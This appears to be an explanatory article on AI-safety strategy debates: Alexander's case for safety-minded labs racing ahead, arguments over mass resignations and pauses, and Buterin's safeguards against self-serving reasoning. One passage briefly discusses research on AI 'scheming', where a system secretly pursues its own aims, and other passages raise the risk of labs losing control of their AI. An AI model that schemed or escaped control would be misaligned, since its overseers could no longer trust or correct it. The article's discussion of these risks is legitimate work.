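Alexander compares two classes of plan. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, and Plan C is everything else. He wants to keep one version of Plan C available, in which safety-minded companies build the most powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. As Mowshowitz summarizes the post, Alexander prefers Plan A but doubts it will happen, and thinks Plan C worked in many of the futures in which humanity survives. Plan C needs companies full of people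 who care about safety. If those people quit, humanity must rely almost entirely on a pause that probably won't happen. Alexander thinks SURA also makes a pause less likely.

The disagreement is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance of getting a global pause, *a* the chance that things go well with one, and *c* the chance that they go well without one. The overall chance that things go well is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If *p* is 10%, *a* is 90% and *c* is 50%, the total is 54%, and 45 of those 54 points come from Plan C. Suppose SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15% but makes Plan C a tenth less likely to work, lowering *c* to 45%. On these numbers Alexander is right, because the total falls to about 52%.

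If Plan C starts with only a 10% chance of working, the same changes raise the total from 18% to about 21%. So a person who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe during a race should favour SURA, even though it makes Plan C worse. Alexander lists this hopelessness about safety among the assumptions that could justify SURA, along with the beliefs that racing is evil whatever its results, that it uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause.

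Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. He expects safety to come from costly precautions, such as monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks risky, and argues that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize sponsored the post, which opens with an advertisement for jobs there and a promise that the sponsorship hasn't affected his views. His economic point is sound regardless of the sponsorship, but a lead helps safety only if the company eventually gives some of it up to take precautions, and the fear of losing the lead gives it a reason never to do so.

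### Objections from Mowshowitz and Irving

Mowshowitz begins from the ordinary intuition that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, unless they have a very good reason to continue. He thinks the case for SURA rests on more than the four assumptions, so refuting them all wouldn't settle the matter. But he agrees with Alexander that a global pause is unlikely enough that people should prepare for it to fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

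His main disagreement is about small changes. Plan C would suffer if every careful employee left every AI company, but it doesn't follow that the next resignation would hurt it. He is unsure whether that resignation would help or hurt, but expects reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C on balance. He also thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm obviously get results. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, is probably the best example, since his departure from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI made news around the world. Most engineers would attract far less attention, but they would also be easier to replace.

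Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal. A company could stop its capability research and say it will resume if nobody follows. It could move the researchers to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with every competitor. The plan to resume is a strong reply to the charge that SURA has no plan for what to do if the race continues.

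However, Irving sees a problem with a conditional pause, because the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really responded. He says companies don't tend to act on such evidence, so persuading one to pause conditionally isn't necessarily easier than persuading it to pause unconditionally. Anthropic's decision four weeks later to delay pretraining had some of the features he wanted, since the delay was limited, was on the company's own terms, and didn't depend on other companies acting first. But a delay of about six weeks is too short to show much about what happens when a leading company stops for longer.

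### Buterin's charge against Plan C

Buterin replied to Alexander on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), in which he claims only medium confidence. He compares Plan C with a tweet by the American entrepreneur Suhail that he calls domineering and jingoistic, and concludes that the two plans are functionally "basically the exact same thing". The argument in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it quickly to have time to do the necessary good things before the bad guys catch up.

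This closely resembles his objection to power maximization, but he starts from an older idea of Alexander's rather than his own 2025 essay. In the 2010s Alexander wrote that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon", because it works better for people who are right, while violence and rhetoric work equally well for everyone. A style of argument with high galaxy brain resistance is also an asymmetric weapon. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite, because anyone who feels sure they are on the good side can use it, and people on both sides of most conflicts feel sure.

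The two plans look alike to a rival. A Chinese laboratory can see American companies building as fast as they can, but it can't see whether they intend to pause later, so it has much the same reason to speed up either way. The plans also share most of their steps, since a company following either one spends years racing.

But they differ at the end. Alexander's version includes a pause among the safety-minded companies and a period spent making the AI safe, and someone who simply wants national dominance has much less reason to do either. They can also differ earlier. Anthropic has promised to let in outside evaluators, and it has delayed training. An egoist could do these things for show, but they put the company at some disadvantage, so they are at least weak evidence of sincerity. Buterin's "exact same" is too strong for a company that accepts real limits now, though it is about right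 for one that only promises to accept them later.

His more damaging objection concerns what happens when several companies follow Plan C. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), each could come to see the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all claim to be protecting the public. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, which also calls itself safety-minded, and nine months ahead of the nearest careless rival. A has nine months to work on safety if A and B trust each other to stop, but only two if they don't. The plan therefore needs the leaders to cooperate when cheating would benefit them most, after years of competing for staff, customers and money.

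Plan C also assumes that somebody can make a superintelligent system safe, and that the leading company can stay in control under pressure. Even if everything works, most of humanity would depend on the winner's generosity. According to EconoTimes, Buterin complains that plans for sharing the wealth mainly concern citizens of the company's own country and give everyone else no legal claim to it.

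For people who worry more about superintelligence than he does, Buterin suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which developers would physically divide a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation controlled the whole model. A company that agreed to this early would give observers evidence of its good motives, which power maximization normally doesn't provide, because an egoist would be giving up the power they wanted. This would be a lot to ask of a company trying to stay ahead, and the governments holding the pieces would still have to cooperate.

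Buterin presents public resignation as one option for worried employees. He also mentions working only on things that benefit society, or leaving the field quietly and with dignity.

### Alexander's answer

Alexander replied on X, and part of his answer appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He says that his first choice has always been a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that if bargaining fails, people should press whichever side they think better to surrender. He thinks war is evil, for instance, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would also like a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want a country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

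This answers the charge that Plan C is just nationalism in politer language, because nationalists of that kind don't put a mutual pause first. It addresses the problem of trust between companies less well, and Alexander concedes that risk without saying how large he thinks it is. The analogies also leave out the reason the staff are worried, which is that a safety-minded company could win the race and still lose control of the AI it built. Ukraine wouldn't face a similar danger from its own shells after winning the war.

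Pace offers analogies that add this danger back. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, so that it can threaten everyone before a worse country does. Pace asks whether anybody would reward the citizens or the racing country.

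In both stories, Pace puts the reader in charge of a government strong enough to deal with both groups, whereas Alexander's argument is about what to do when no such authority exists. Pace's final analogy avoids this problem. An employee works on AI safety at a company that decides to build a doomsday device, arguing that its people are more upstanding than its competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. Quitting seems like the obvious choice, but less so if the device has a fair chance of curing most diseases and the competitor will finish its own a few months later, which is roughly how Alexander sees the situation.

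## The safeguards Buterin recommends and how readers responded

In Pace's last example, whether quitting looks right depends on guesses about cures, competitors and the chance of disaster, and an employee who enjoys the job can easily make guesses that favour staying. To guard against this, Buterin recommends in his 2025 essay that people follow hard rules with a very high bar for exceptions and avoid financial and social stakes that bias their judgment.

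### Hard rules

Deontologists judge an act by whether it respects certain duties or rules, such as not stealing, and not just by its results. Consequentialists judge it only by its results, so they can ask why anyone needs the rule against theft. If theft is wrong because it usually hurts the victim more than it helps the thief, why not drop the rule and steal whenever the benefit is larger than the harm?

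Buterin answers that people are very good at persuading themselves that what they already want to do is best for everyone. Suppose a would-be thief sincerely tries to compare benefit and harm, but sees benefits as twice their true size and harms as half. The thief will approve any theft whose true benefit is more than a quarter of its true harm. For example, a theft that does $1,000 of harm and $300 of good will seem to do $500 of harm and $600 of good.

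A high bar for exceptions corrects for this. If the same thief may steal only when the benefit seems at least ten times the harm, the true benefit must be at least two and a half times the harm. This rule still easily allows someone to take a stranger's boat to reach a drowning child, but it also forbids some thefts that would have done slightly more good than harm.

But a numerical threshold fails if people exaggerate the benefits enough. The speaker who wanted to remove an ethnic minority promised a country twelve times richer, and anyone allowed to count forty quadrillion future people can meet any threshold. Exceptions therefore also need another limit, such as a requirement that the emergency is happening now and that bystanders can see it.

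Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX, had said he would give away nearly all of his fortune. In 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud for taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers. It is hard to know how far he believed he was doing good, but a rule against spending customers' deposits would have forbidden what he did regardless. Rules have a big advantage over Buterin's remarks about motive because nobody has to know what the rule-breaker was thinking.

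Rule utilitarianism is an attempt to keep the rules without giving up the focus on results. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure results by total well-being. A rule utilitarian chooses the rules that would produce the most well-being if people generally followed them, then follows those rules in each case without recalculating. In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that someone who knows that breaking a rule would do more good, and follows it anyway, is guilty of "rule worship". The reply is that people in this position rarely know this and have only an estimate, made by someone with an interest in the answer.

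This reply is sound, but it gives a consequentialist only a conditional reason to follow the rule. *SBF's comments on ethics are no surprise to virtue ethicists* describes a similar compromise, in which people argue on consequentialist grounds that it is generally right to act as if virtue ethics, the theory that puts good character first, were true. The post criticizes this for reinterpreting a rival theory to suit consequentialists. In practice, someone who follows a rule only because it produces better results on average can also reconsider it whenever the stakes seem unusual, which is often when the temptation to break it is greatest.

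### Where rules fail

People can choose rules that suit them, just as they can choose arguments that suit them. An AI executive might sincerely adopt the rule "never let a reckless company get there first", which would permit almost anything. People can also reinterpret a good rule. Bankman-Fried, for example, testified that he had believed his trading firm's borrowing from FTX was permissible. Old rules that nearly everyone shares, such as the rule against stealing, are harder to bend, because the person tempted to break them didn't write them and other people have a fair idea of what counts as breaking them.

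Rules can also conflict, though prohibitions do so less often than duties to act. A person can avoid killing, stealing and defrauding at once, if necessary by doing nothing. But an engineer who has promised confidentiality and thinks the public needs a warning about a dangerous model must break the promise or withhold the warning.

A list of only prohibitions avoids most of these conflicts, but it lets people stand by while others do harm. *Notes on dynamism power and virtue* describes the opposing view, that some decision-makers are so irresponsible that giving up power to stay blameless is irresponsible too. Its writer feels torn between the two views.

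How much harm a rigid rule does depends on how often people are right when they feel sure they have found an exception. If someone feels sure 50 times and is right once, keeping the rule is better unless that one exception would do more good than the other 49 would do harm. If they are right 25 times out of 50, the rule is probably bad. Nobody has measured these rates. They are presumably very low for people who would profit from a theft, and much higher for an employee who would gain nothing by breaking a confidentiality agreement.

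Hard rules work best against familiar wrongs such as theft, and building AI isn't one of them. A rule against exposing strangers to a risk of death would also forbid driving, unless it set a threshold for acceptable risk. An AI engineer would then have to estimate probabilities again to apply it. Buterin's career advice therefore has to rest mostly on his other safeguard.

### Financial and social bags

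In crypto slang, a person's "bags" are the assets they hold, and Buterin extends the word to any financial or social stake that biases judgment. An employee who believes their company should stop might have to forfeit $2 million in shares to resign over it. If most of their friends work there too, they may also lose their social life. The financial stake is easier to deal with because the employee can sell shares or give them away, and can disclose exactly how much they hold.

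Buterin therefore advises people who want to work on AI safety not to work for a company that is speeding up "frontier fully-autonomous AI capabilities progress" and not to live in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The advice about employment still allows plenty of AI work, such as building assistive tools or working at independent safety organisations. But it depends on the employer, not the job, so it rules out even safety research at frontier companies, though the people doing it have the best case for staying. This strictness makes the advice hard to bend, because it is easy to check who pays an employee's salary, while an employee can argue for years about whether a project counts as safety work.

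The main reason to ignore the advice is access to the best models, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this reason is weaker than it sounds. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. But access varies within the companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

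Employers also influence what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected not to be allowed to publish had less reason to start a project. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If so, a scientist can have sound private judgment and still contribute to a biased public record. However, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well insulated from the commercial side, though he suspects this has changed.

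Moving to a non-profit removes the shares but not every financial stake. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with strong ties to effective altruism, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". Researchers who depend on one large funder have a reason to agree with it. But Transformer published the criticism even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so a financial stake doesn't always decide what people say.

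### Leaving the Bay Area

The Bay Area shows the social side of the problem. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher there without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier company. Funders and researchers work in the same few buildings, and Transformer warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

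Buterin's advice seems aimed at people who might grow comfortable with building dangerous AI because their friends build it. But the same closeness can make people too quick to see danger. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper compares this research to studies of ape language 50 years ago and warns that concerned researchers may over-interpret what they see. A small, overlapping group of researchers from one tight-knit community wrote most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour. A researcher who moved away might therefore become less worried about AI, which is probably not what Buterin intends.

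Living close to the work has benefits. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team, Dovetail, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in frontier AI feels more like three years in other fields. People who hear about new work from friends don't have to wait. Beginners would lose the most by staying away, because they have no contacts yet, while established researchers could leave and keep most of theirs.

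Geography is also a crude measure of independence. London is the field's other main centre, and much of the discussion takes place online. Somebody in Berkeley whose friends are mostly teachers and nurses may be more independent than somebody in London who shares a house with three colleagues. "Don't live in the Bay Area" is very easy to check, but it is a much less accurate guide to independence than Buterin's advice about employment. A newcomer who spent a year there and then left might gain many of the contacts with less pressure to conform.

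### Buterin's own stakes

Buterin holds an enormous bag by this standard. Much of his wealth is in ETH, and his reputation and many of his friendships depend on Ethereum. Selling his ETH wouldn't be simple, since other holders might panic if a co-founder sold.

Buterin still argues publicly about what gives ETH its value. Ethereum destroys, or "burns", part of each transaction fee, which makes the remaining ETH scarcer, so some investors value ETH by its fees, as they would a company by its profits. Abrams (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin says ETH should be valued as a store of value*, reports that Buterin thinks the argument for this approach "never was as strong as it seemed". He thinks ETH should be valued as a store of value, something people hold to preserve their wealth, like gold. He added that maximizing fees would force Ethereum to operate like a major corporation.

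Buterin deserves some credit for giving up an argument that had helped to sell ETH. But the fee argument is easier to check than the store-of-value argument he now prefers. Suppose a network burns $1 billion of fees a year and buyers want a 5% return. If fees never grow, the burning justifies a value of $20 billion. A buyer who values the network at $300 billion on fees alone must expect them to grow by about 4.7% a year forever, and a sceptic can compare that with the growth so far. There is no similar calculation for a store of value, which is worth whatever people will pay to hold it. Buterin may still be right, since gold has held its value for centuries without earning anything, but his new argument has lower galaxy brain resistance than the old one.

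Having no stake wouldn't necessarily be better, because a founder who had sold everything would have less reason to care whether Ethereum worked. But ETH is a flawed incentive, since its price can rise because Ethereum has become more useful or because its promoters have become more persuasive, and Buterin gains either way. He has much less money at stake in what AI engineers do, so this suspicion barely applies to his career advice to them, though he also gives up nothing when they follow it.

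### The response

The essay drew few early responses, most of them approving. The main argument about quitting came a year later, with the SURA dispute. Some of the crypto press treated the essay as market news. On the day it came out, Blockchain.News' *Vitalik Buterin posts Galaxy brain resistance essay link on X* (2025) told ETH traders what to "review now", though it admitted that the announcement contained no market guidance.

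Dicki (2025), in *Understanding 'Galaxy Brain Resistance' in Argumentation*, summarised the essay the same day without criticising it. The summary covers both safeguards but never mentions AI, describing inevitabilism as a belief about "certain technological advancements". It reduces the advice on where to live to a remark about being mindful of one's physical environment, and doesn't say that Buterin was advising anyone to turn down a job. The crypto exchange MEXC carried the article on its site.

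Other readers were more interested in the AI argument. Nick R.J.'s blog post *More on Inevitability* (2025) reproduced Buterin's objections to inevitabilism as "more reasons to dismiss inevitability", but added no argument of his own. On LessWrong, *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance* highlighted Buterin's advice for would-be safety researchers.

In a LessWrong discussion about how persuasive ideas can take over even very clever people, one commenter cited Buterin's essay and agreed that longtermism and arguments for concentrating power can justify almost anything. But the commenter wouldn't dismiss such arguments outright, because they are "convincing for a reason", and suggested checking whether the author has strong principles, how the author means to reach the goal, and what the author would trade away for it. These checks are looser than Buterin's rules, and a charming author could pass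 the first without having any principles.

A different proposal was that virtue and emotional health protect people from bad ideas. The person who started the discussion worried that, taken too far, these defences also stop people from doing whole categories of things they should do, as when activists become so self-sacrificing that they pass up actions that would do good. That comment wasn't about Buterin's hard rules, but a similar worry applies to them, since someone who ignores every clever argument will also ignore the good ones. Twenty years ago, most people thought the claim that superintelligent AI might kill everyone should be ignored. Buterin's rules would have done little damage there, because they restrict what people do, not what they think about. Someone who refuses to steal or defraud can still take a strange idea seriously, study it and warn others.
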